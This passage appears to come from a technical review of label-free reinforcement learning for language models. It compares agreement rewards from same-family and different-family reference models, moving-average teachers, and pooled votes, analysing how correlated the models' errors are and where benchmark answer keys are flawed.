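Complementarity also doesn't show which model is right when the two differ. Exactly one of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is correct on 29.4% of the problems, but the published figures imply that Llama is right and Qwen is wrong on only 5 to 7% of all problems. A second sample from Qwen2.5-7B is right where the first is wrong on about 9.5%. This comparison slightly understates Llama's usefulness, because a majority vote over Qwen's samples would capture many of the second sample's corrections, while Llama can solve some problems that Qwen consistently gets wrong.

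Random sampling affects all of these figures. A model paired with itself would have a κ of 1 if it always gave the same answer, so the 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B shows how much chance there is in a single response. Psychologists deal with the same problem in test scores by dividing the correlation between two tests by the geometric mean of each test's correlation with its own repeat:

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_{AA}\,\rho_{BB}}}$$

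Estimated this way, the correlation between two models' chances of solving each problem is about 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, and about 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a κ of 0.42 does not mean the models are nearly independent. Voting over a dozen samples removes most of the randomness from a reference model's answer, and what remains mostly reflects which problems are hard for both models.

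### Larger models and other subjects

Liu's average correlations show a much smaller difference between families, 0.52 within one (three Qwen models of different sizes) against 0.47 across several, but they conceal large differences among benchmarks:

| Models compared | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME-2024 | AIME-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
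| Same family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

On three of the five benchmarks, models from different families have more strongly correlated errors than the Qwen models do. The overall advantage of mixing families comes from MATH-500 and AIME-2024, which has 30 questions. Without the two AIME sets, the average correlation is 0.48 among the Qwen models and 0.47 across families.

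The choice of subject therefore explains most of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. On competition mathematics, which both studies tested, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowers the correlation by 0.10 in Liu's data and κ by 0.13 in Yang and colleagues' data. The difference between κ and ρ explains little of the disagreement, since the κ of 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B converts to a ρ of about 0.45.

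The models in the two studies also differ in strength. Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that fail about half of the problems. Liu's models fail about one MATH-500 problem in twenty, so a larger share of their errors may come from faulty questions, which affect every family. Decoding may also matter, because Liu generated single answers without random sampling, which removes noise that lowers every correlation in the other experiment.

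Liu's results are more favorable to sibling models. On MATH-500, ρ falls from 0.67 for repeated samples to 0.57 for Qwen models of different sizes, a larger drop than Yang and colleagues found. Some of this drop could arise because unequal accuracy limits how high ρ can be, especially when errors are rare. Repeated samples of one model have equal accuracy, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

Size can also distort comparisons between families. Gorbett and colleagues found that errors on true-or-false claims were less correlated across families than within them. The difference remained when they kept only the families with more than one model. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.30 across them, and with the other it was 0.42 and 0.38. When they also required the two models to be of similar size, the difference was no longer statistically significant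 in the remaining 72 comparisons.

### Accurate models err more alike

Twelve pairs are too few to separate the effects of developer, size and accuracy. Kim and colleagues had enough models to try, with 71 from Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Each of the open models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two open models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

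They then ran a regression on pairs of models, with this rate of agreement on joint errors as the outcome. The table gives the change in this rate in percentage points. For size and accuracy, it is the change per standard deviation.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Greater difference in size | −2.2 | not available |
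| Higher accuracy of the first model | +1.4 | +5.5 |
| Higher accuracy of the second model | +1.3 | +5.4 |
| Product of the two accuracies | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last row is an interaction, which adds to the effect when both models are strong. Two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average should agree on their errors 13.6 points more often than two average models, whereas sharing a developer adds only 2.2 points. Among the Hugging Face models, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, which is less than sharing a developer adds. An increase of two standard deviations adds 14.5 points, about as much as sharing both developer and architecture. Strong pairs may still be the better choice because they make fewer joint errors.

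Many of the Hugging Face models are users' fine-tuned versions of published models, so the regression's architecture coefficient may partly reflect shared weights. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so the very small standard errors probably overstate the certainty. The features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on Helm. On a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, more accurate models again made more similar errors, but the effect of a shared developer was not statistically significant.

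Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training contributes to it. A preliminary check of Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, suggested that changing the architecture is unlikely to restore diversity.

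Wrong answer keys could account for part of the trend. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and two models both give the true answer on those questions, so both are marked wrong. These questions make up 6% of the models' joint errors if both are marked wrong on 50% of the benchmark, but 30% if both are marked wrong on only 10%. Better models would therefore appear to err more alike even if their real mistakes were no more similar. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly, but that doesn't rule out faulty keys.

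### What similarity does to a reward

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key and scored the other models against them, which amounts to an agreement reward with one reference model. Less accurate models received inflated scores because mistakes they shared with the reference counted as correct. Some of the most inflated scores went to models from the reference's own developer. More accurate models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the reference was wrong. A policy that becomes more accurate than its reference would lose reward in the same way.

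The bias also appears when a model judges written answers instead of matching them to its own. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge answers to questions from MMLU-Pro. It accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge, as measured by CAPA, got higher scores even after controlling for accuracy.

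In a second experiment in the same paper, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where its initial errors were less like its supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

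They then looked for knowledge that could only have come from the supervisor. They took the test questions that the smaller model got right and the larger model got wrong even after training on true labels. When the larger model was trained on the smaller model's labels instead, it answered 42% of these questions correctly. This was supervised fine-tuning, where the student sees the label. In reinforcement learning, the policy must produce the right answer before a reference can reward it, so a dissimilar reference may help less.

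### Errors that every family makes

Choosing a reference model from another family can't help with a question that all families get wrong in the same way. Bradley (2024) looked for such questions in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, using the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro. All 37 failed 160 of the more than 12,000 questions. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would give, to 100%.

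All 37 models gave the same wrong answer on only one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. Six of these seven questions were flawed, because either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Where the key is wrong and the models are right, the pool's pseudo-label would be better than the official answer. A measured shared-error floor can therefore make a pool look worse than it is.

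Liu's six unanimous errors on GPQA are a milder example. Two of them were only grading mistakes. In one, the models answered "1, 2, and 4" and the key had "1, 2, 4". Removing these two lowers the floor from 3.0% to 2.0%.

Liu counts the other four as real shared errors and traces each to a common convention or habit. Two are the enthalpy in the wrong unit and the miscounted revolutions in a synchrocyclotron. In the third, all four models left the same stereochemical descriptors out of the name of a fluorinated product. In the fourth, they answered a question about an absorption line with the 21 cm hydrogen line, while the answer key gave the cold atomic interstellar medium. The enthalpy and hydrogen-line answers are arguably incomplete rather than mistaken. Three of the four models came from outside the Qwen family, which made no difference on these questions.

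In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether models from two American companies share more errors than chance would explain. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 GPQA questions repeatedly, and Ding compared their majority answers. Ding estimated the chance rate by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any general preference for a particular answer letter.

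| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The counts are small, and Ding calls the comparison exploratory. On the questions with shared errors, GPT-4.1 gave its wrong answer in roughly 85% of its samples, so sampling it more often wouldn't have exposed the mistake. All four models failed six of the 46 questions, and some of the answer keys for these also look doubtful. On one question, the key was B and every model answered D.

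### Where the similarity comes from

Flawed questions are the best-documented cause of shared mistakes, because people can find the flaws by reading the questions. They matter less for training than for measurement, though ambiguous questions cause problems for both.

The format of multiple-choice tests can also make two models' mistakes similar. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's majority choice stayed with the same content on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Models with the same position bias would make some of the same mistakes without sharing any misconception. Bradley found that the wording of the options matters too, since GPT-4o still strongly preferred certain answers without the question in the prompt.

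Both effects should be weaker for mathematics with free-form answers. The small models that Yang and colleagues tested on such problems gave the same wrong answer on 6 to 20% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues found averages of 42% and 60% on multiple-choice tests. Leaderboard similarity figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a pool will agree on a wrong answer in mathematics.

Shared training data is the most obvious explanation for similar mistakes, but the evidence for it is indirect. Developers draw on much of the same public web text, and Ding lists shared pretraining data among the possible causes, but neither Ding nor Kim and colleagues compared the models' training sets. In the regression, a shared developer and architecture are associated with more similar errors, which would fit shared data, methods or weights.

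Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, could pass mistakes from one company's models to another's. Goel and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing only models from different developers, but this can't exclude a model that learned from a competitor's.

Kim and colleagues found a possible case of hidden shared ancestry. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these and differed on about four. Two Llama models with a known common base agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models, and the answers alone can't show whether the cause was shared weights, distillation or a mistake in the leaderboard's records. Using both models as references would have been almost the same as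 counting one model twice, and only a comparison of their wrong answers would have revealed this.

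## Reference models from different families

Models from different families fail on partly different problems, and researchers have tried to use that difference as a training signal. *CoRe* (2026) attributes this to differences in architecture, pretraining data and post-training, and reports large gains when such models collaborate during training. For agreement rewards, the most detailed evidence comes from Co-RL, in which Yang and colleagues train models on each other's votes. Their experiments vary both the partner and the method, so they give some idea of how much of the gain depends on family.

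### How Co-RL works

Co-RL keeps the usual training step but takes each model's pseudo-label from its partner's majority vote. The models share no weights or gradients. Language models give 12 responses to each question, and models that also take images give 8. In a tie, the answer sampled first wins. Three or more models form a ring, and each takes its labels from the model before it.

In theory, a model should not be paired with a copy of itself. Both models end up right only if their starting probabilities of being right add up to more than 1, and identical models meet that condition only where self-rewarding would have worked anyway.

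Complementary models could gain much more. Yang and colleagues give an extreme example. Model A has a 0.9 probability of being right on half of the questions and 0.2 on the rest, while model B has the reverse. Each model would end up right on half of the questions if trained on its own vote, but on all of them if the two were trained on each other's votes. Real pairs are far less complementary, because problems that are hard for one small model are mostly hard for another.

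Two pairs of language models were trained on the harder MATH problems without the answers. One pair was Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the other was Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama models were already instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not, so the partners differ in more than family.

The baselines include TTRL, as well as GRPO with the true answers. RENT and Intuitor reward confident token predictions instead of votes. Co-rewarding-II is the moving-average method of Zhang and colleagues.

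### Results for language models

The main variant, Co-RL+, makes two changes at once. It pairs models from different families and gives one of them a rewritten version of every question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote these versions, mostly by setting the problem in a concrete scenario. For example, it turned a question about the asymptotes of a function into one about the temperature of a chemical reaction, with the same answer.

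The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks in mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC), programming (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) and science (GPQA).

| Policy | Before training | TTRL | Best other label-free baseline | Co-RL+ | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
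| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ beats TTRL by 0.8 to 3.4 points, but the gains are uneven across subjects. Llama-3.2-3B gains 3.0 points over TTRL in mathematics and does slightly worse than TTRL on the other four benchmarks combined. More than half of Llama-3.1-8B's gain comes from GPQA, where it scores 27.3 against 21.2 for TTRL, a difference of 12 questions out of 198. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25. The gains in mathematics are steadier, at 1.6 to 3.0 points for every model.

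Co-RL+ also beats training on the true answers for all four models, but that baseline is not a strong one. TTRL roughly matches it on both 3B models, even though some of TTRL's labels are wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on the true answers gave better results in mathematics, and Co-RL+ leads overall only because of GPQA.

Co-RL without rephrasing also had a higher average score than CoMAS, a method in which several models discuss each question and one acts as judge. Starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Co-RL averaged 63.0 on a different set of seven benchmarks, against 58.9 for CoMAS and 58.2 for TTRL. The biggest difference was on MATH-500, where Co-RL scored 68.6 and CoMAS scored 55.8. The programming scores are harder to compare because Yang and colleagues changed how the test picks a final program. They did so because the original procedure passed a response that quoted several programs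 if any of them worked.

### How much of the gain comes from family

Yang and colleagues compared four set-ups on the same four models to isolate the effect of each component. They also measured how often the two partners' majority votes agreed at the end of training.

| Set-up | Source of the pseudo-label | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | The policy itself | 100% |
| Co-RL, same family | A second copy of the same model, trained separately | 79.8% |
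| Co-RL, different family | A model from another family | 68.4% |
| Co-RL+ | A model from another family, with rephrased questions for one partner | 60.4% |

Average accuracy rises at every step, from 47.9 for TTRL to 49.8 for Co-RL+, so the different-family variant beat the same-family variant even without rephrasing. But the total rise is only 1.9 points, and the change of family accounts for only part of it. The rest comes from using a separately trained partner and from rephrasing.

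The second copy helped too, although the theory predicts that it shouldn't. The two copies learn from different random samples and become less alike, which may make it harder for a mistake to reinforce itself.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.9 with TTRL and 58.2 with Llama-3.1-8B as its partner. Adding rephrasing barely changed the result, at 58.3. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as its partner, it scored 57.4, so a partner from its own family gave a gain of 2.5 points over TTRL, compared with 3.3 for the Llama partner. TTRL also deteriorated late in training on this model, which makes any alternative look better.

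The remaining 0.8 points are interesting despite their small size, because Llama-3.1-8B was the less accurate partner before training, scoring 49.6 on MATH-500 against 55.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. If only accuracy mattered, Llama-3.1-8B should have been the worse partner.

A likely explanation is that Llama's wrong labels did less harm, because before training it gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-7B only about half as often as Qwen2.5-3B did. But the two set-ups' scores differ by less than a point, and Llama and Qwen2.5-3B also differ in size and instruction tuning.

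The same-family control shows only that a model from another family is a better partner than a duplicate. Developers will more often choose between a model from another family and a differently trained model from the same family. A proper test would give one policy several partners of similar size and accuracy, some from its own family and some from others. The comparison between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to that.

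### What twelve runs can show

Yang and colleagues also compared each model's gain over TTRL with how much it disagreed with its partner at the end of training. Across twelve runs (four models in three Co-RL set-ups), the repeated-measures correlation was 0.88 (p = 0.002). This type of correlation removes each model's own average, so it measures whether a given model gained more in the set-ups where it disagreed more with its partner.

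Removing four averages and fitting one slope leaves only seven degrees of freedom from the twelve runs. The results are also not independent, because each cross-family pair supplies two of the twelve from one joint training run.

The bigger problem is that other things changed along with disagreement. Moving from a duplicate to an outside model also changes the partner's accuracy and, for these pairs, whether it has had instruction tuning. The last step adds new question text. Anything that changes in the same order as disagreement would also correlate with the gain. The result supports the claim that the more diverse set-ups worked better for these four models, but it can't show that disagreement was the cause. Nor can it show that a developer should look for the partner that disagrees most, since a model that guessed at random would disagree with the policy nearly all the time and teach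 it nothing.

Disagreement also partly measures a gap in skill. After Co-RL+ training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.4 on MATH-500 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6. Two models with those scores must disagree on at least 21% of the problems, even if Qwen solves everything that Llama solves. That limits their agreement to about 79%, which is roughly the level that pairs of identical models reached. Some of the fall from 79.8% to 68.4% may therefore come from unequal ability rather than independent mistakes.

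### The same budget for both methods

To account for Co-RL's doubled compute, Yang and colleagues also trained both members of a pair separately with TTRL. They then evaluated each method by voting over eight responses per test question, either all from a single model or four from each member of a pair. The table gives the average over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B alone | Llama-3.2-3B alone | Both voting together |
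|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, separately | 65.6 | 49.8 | 64.9 |
| Co-RL | 65.9 | 59.9 | 66.9 |

Adding Llama's votes makes Qwen slightly worse when the two are trained separately. After Co-RL, the two together beat either one alone and beat the TTRL pair by 2.0 points, an advantage that can't come from the extra training compute.

The individual results are less clear. Llama gains 10.1 points, but most of that comes from GSM8K, where the TTRL version scored only 65.7 with eight votes. In the main results, a single response from a TTRL-trained Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.9 on the same benchmark. A vote should do better than a single response, so something probably went wrong in that run or in its grading. Without GSM8K, Llama's gain is 4.4 points and Qwen's is 0.8. A developer who only wanted the Qwen model would have done a second training run for very little gain.

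### Vision-language models

Co-RL also works on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-VL models with InternVL3.5 models and trained them on two sets of visual mathematics problems, open-r1 and MMR1, without rephrasing. The two families are more closely related than their names suggest, because the language part of InternVL3.5 is built on Qwen3. The scores are averages over four visual reasoning benchmarks.

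| Policy | Training set | Before training | TTRL | Co-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | open-r1 | 39.71 | 42.42 | 43.38 | 42.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMR1 | 39.71 | 41.37 | 42.88 | 44.07 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | open-r1 | 43.49 | 47.48 | 47.87 | 48.11 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | MMR1 | 43.49 | 47.93 | 47.76 | 47.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open-r1 | 51.93 | 47.95 | 54.42 | 52.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMR1 | 51.93 | 52.03 | 53.56 | 53.47 |
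| InternVL3.5-8B | open-r1 | 71.43 | 73.20 | 73.05 | 72.96 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMR1 | 71.43 | 73.72 | 74.20 | 73.97 |

Co-RL beats TTRL in six of the eight cases. Its largest lead, 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on open-r1, is mostly because TTRL left that model worse than before training.

Almost all the gains went to the Qwen models, which scored 1.0 to 6.5 points higher than with TTRL. The InternVL results ranged from 0.2 points worse to 0.5 points better. InternVL was the stronger model in both pairs, by nearly 20 points in the larger pair. The simplest explanation is that the weaker model benefited from more accurate labels, and independence may have had little to do with it. Still, the stronger model lost almost nothing by taking its labels from a much weaker one.

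Trained on open-r1 with equal budgets, the smaller pair voting together scored 50.9 after Co-RL and 48.8 after separate TTRL training. On MMR1 the scores were 52.3 and 49.2. Yang and colleagues also compared Co-RL with MM-UPT, a self-rewarding method for vision-language models that uses a TTRL-style vote. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 55.2 with Co-RL and 53.2 with MM-UPT, and Co-RL used about a quarter of the training budget.

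### Four developers' models in one vote

Models can also pool their votes instead of exchanging labels. In *Wisdom of the Crowd*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models from different developers on a shared pseudo-label, using a method called reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback (RLCCF). Each model answers a question 16 times, and all 64 answers go into one vote that gives more weight to models with more consistent answers. Each model then earns a reward for matching the winning answer. Unlike in Co-RL, the policy helps determine its own label, because it supplies a quarter of the answers.

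The training set had only 700 MATH problems. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained each model alone with TTRL, also with 64 answers per vote. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | RLCCF | Gain over TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 40.60 | +0.29 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 38.48 | +1.52 |
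| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.80 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.51 | +1.51 |
| All four voting together | 48.70 | 48.06 | 50.90 | +2.84 |

GLM and Llama each gain 1.5 points over TTRL, while Qwen gains 0.3 and InternLM almost nothing. The models that do best under TTRL gain the least from the others' votes. The weighting also matters, since Qwen and InternLM score slightly below their TTRL results with a plain vote.

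The group vote shows a larger effect. Training the four models separately with TTRL improved each one but lowered the score of their joint vote from 48.7 to 48.1, while training them on a shared label raised it to 50.9. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the separately trained models each became more certain of a different answer, and the vote came out wrong.

Six problems account for 2.3 points of that 2.8-point gain, because the average gives the four benchmarks equal weight and two of them are small. RLCCF's vote was right on five more of the 83 AMC problems than TTRL's, and on one more of the 30 AIME problems.

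The claim that the pool improved the reward itself has better support. Yuan and colleagues tracked pseudo-label accuracy and reward accuracy during training, and both stayed higher for RLCCF than for TTRL with the same number of votes. Their theoretical explanation is weaker because it assumes that differences in developer, architecture and training data make the models' biases independent, so that they average out to zero. Measured errors are clearly correlated across families, so adding models from more developers won't make the bias disappear.

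RLCCF also has no same-family control, so the results can't show that the mix of developers was responsible. Four separately trained Qwen models might have done as well. Yuan and colleagues illustrate complementary skills with an experiment on two models from one family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. On a mix of mathematics and code problems, each model alone was good only at its own subject, while the pair improved steadily during training and did better overall.

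### Consensus answers as a fine-tuning target

Liu tested cross-family labels with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is simpler than GRPO. The policy answers each question eight times, a program keeps up to two responses whose final answer matches a target, and the policy then trains to imitate those responses. This method doesn't penalize responses that don't match, so a bad label has a different effect than it would under GRPO.

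The experiment compared three targets: the consensus of three other models, the policy's own majority answer, and the true answer. The other models were Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, all outside the Qwen family. The policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and the base model Qwen2.5-7B, and both trained on 6,000 grade-school problems from GSM8K. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

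| Policy | Target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Other models' consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Other models' consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B | True answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

Training the 1.5B policy on the other models' consensus answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy three times as much as training it on its own majority answers, and achieved most of the gain from training on true answers. But both label-free targets lowered its accuracy on GPQA and on GSM8K, whose problems it had trained on.

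At 7B, the cross-model reward no longer has an advantage on MATH-500. The self-reward, based on the policy's own majority, did slightly better there and on GPQA, and the cross-model reward did better only on GSM8K. These figures contradict Liu's claim that the cross-model reward matches or exceeds the self-reward on every benchmark at this size, although the two shortfalls are only 0.5 and 0.6 points.

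Each result comes from a single training run, and the 7B scores on GSM8K give some idea of the noise. True answers produced a smaller gain there than either label-free target, a difference that label quality can't explain.

Liu attributes the narrower gap at 7B to the stronger policy, whose own majority answer is already a good enough target. That is plausible, but it also means the 1.5B result may be due more to the outside models' competence than to their independence. Two of the three outside models were 7B mathematics specialists, and a 1.5B policy would probably have benefited from their labels regardless of the models' family. Including a larger Qwen model as a fourth target would have helped show which factor mattered more.

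The policy also needs room to improve. When Liu tried Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 76% on MATH-500, none of the targets, including the true answers, changed its accuracy.

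## Checkpoints and fine-tuned copies of one base model

A partner from another family can be much weaker or stronger than the policy. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, outscored its Qwen partner by nearly 20 points. A copy of the policy's base model avoids this mismatch because it starts with the same accuracy as the policy.

Copies are also easy to combine. They have the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into the units a model processes), so one copy can train directly on another's responses. Their weights correspond one to one, so a developer can average them. Several training methods depend on these properties, but a plain vote doesn't, because it only compares final answers.

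The drawback is that copies of one base model learned from the same pretraining data, including its misconceptions. A new copy gives every answer with the same probability as the original, so a vote over the two is only a larger sample from one model. The copy can add information only through differences that arise later. An earlier checkpoint differs from the policy only by the training it has missed, and a moving average of the policy's weights follows that training with a delay. Copies that train on different random samples or different questions can drift further apart, and copies with different fine-tuning recipes may share little beyond their pretraining.

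### A teacher that lags behind the policy

In Co-rewarding-II, the moving-average method of Zhang and colleagues, the policy and the reference model, which they call the teacher, each write eight responses to every question. The teacher's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, but the teacher never trains on a reward of its own. Its weights move toward the policy's by the fraction 1 − α at each step, and α rises along a cosine curve:

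$$\alpha_k = \alpha_{\text{end}} - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}}-\alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

Here k is the current step, K is the total number of steps, and α runs from 0.99 to 0.9999. (The published formula has 1 in place of the first $\alpha_{\text{end}}$, which would bring the teacher to a complete stop at the last step.)

At α = 0.99 the teacher closes 1% of the gap at each step, so it would need 69 steps to get halfway to a fixed policy. By the end it closes only 0.01% per step. Multiplying out the values of α over a 300-step run gives a final teacher that is a weighted average of about 22% the starting model, 53% the policy's first 150 steps and 25% its last 150. The teacher therefore lags well behind the policy throughout the run.

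Zhang and colleagues trained models on three sets of mathematics questions: MATH (7,500 questions), DAPO-14k (about 14,100) and Open-RS (7,000). On the first two, they also tested a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher. The table gives average scores on MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024, calculated from their results.

| Policy | Training set | Own vote | Frozen copy | Moving average | True answers |
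|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-14k | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO-14k | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

Taking the vote from a frozen copy changed the average by −0.1 to +1.9 points. Updating the copy to track the policy added another 1.3 to 2.8 points.

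Pseudo-label accuracy suggests why. On DAPO-14k with Qwen3-4B-Base, the frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% correct for the whole run, while the moving-average teacher's improved steadily. The accuracy of the policy's own vote rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. A frozen model's answers vary only through sampling noise, so its labels neither improve nor degrade during training.

The moving average compares less favourably with true answers than the average scores suggest. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k with true answers gave a surprisingly low score of 87.2 on GSM8K, against 94.0 for the moving average. On the harder MATH-500, training with true answers scored 86.6, against 80.6 for the moving average.

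The moving average didn't help every model. The two smallest Qwen models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on MATH with the moving average than with their own vote. Its largest lead, 11.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, comes mostly from GSM8K, where the own-vote model scored only 64.1.

### What the delay protects against

Stability is the stronger argument for a moving average. Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy on 5,000 MATH test questions during training. Training on the policy's own vote collapsed in several runs, but Co-rewarding-II stayed stable with every model they tracked on MATH and DAPO-14k.

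The main accuracy results understate this difference because they include at least some own-vote scores from before the collapse. For Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, the reported MATH-500 score is 73.4, but the score after the collapse was 2.8.

A related method, Co-rewarding-I, still takes votes from the current policy, but on a reworded version of each question. Training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Rewording the question while keeping the current weights was therefore less reliable than using older weights.

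The delay probably explains the stability better than independent mistakes do. If the policy starts to answer 0 to everything because its own vote would reward that, an older teacher keeps giving its earlier answers for dozens of steps, and responses ending in 0 earn nothing in the meantime. The delay doesn't protect against a misconception from pretraining, because the teacher has had it from the start.

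### Reruns by other researchers

Two other groups have tested the method, with weaker results. In Yang and colleagues' Co-RL experiments, the moving average scored 1.7 points below TTRL on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.3 below on Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over seven benchmarks. It scored 0.9 points above TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.5 above on Llama-3.1-8B.

Oddly, both groups got lower scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench with the moving average than without it. In Yang and colleagues' runs, Qwen2.5-7B scored 15.4 after training with the moving average and 24.3 after TTRL. Zhang and colleagues report a similar gap, with 8.3 for the moving average and 15.5 for the policy's own vote. Neither group explains the difference.

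Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, tested a method they call Co-Reward, whose teacher is a slowly updated moving average, as in Co-rewarding-II. They trained four models on DAPO-14k and gave every method 32 responses per question. Training with this teacher scored 0 to 0.7 points higher than training with the policy's own vote, averaged over eight benchmarks.

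Those gaps are too small to mean much individually. Wang and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B-Base five times with different random samples. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the benchmarks, was 0.69 points for the policy's own vote and 0.76 for the moving average. The two methods differed by 0.4 points on that model.

Their set-up also gave the model's own vote a better chance than Zhang and colleagues' did, with 32 responses per vote instead of eight and a third of the learning rate. They also checked accuracy on labelled validation questions every 20 steps and kept the best checkpoint, so a late collapse would not count against a method. A developer without labels can't choose a checkpoint that way.

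Wang and colleagues' main proposal is to average a response's reward over many possible votes, because the reward depends partly on which other responses happen to be in the vote. This raised scores for the policy's own vote by 1.7 to 2.6 points. With the same averaging for both methods, the moving-average teacher scored 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than the policy's own vote. In these experiments, averaging therefore improved scores more than switching to the teacher's vote did.

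### Two copies that label each other

A reference model that is a moving average of the policy can only follow it. In the same-family variant of Co-RL, Yang and colleagues instead train two copies of one model on each other's votes. Both copies train on the same questions, so they can diverge only because their answers are sampled randomly.

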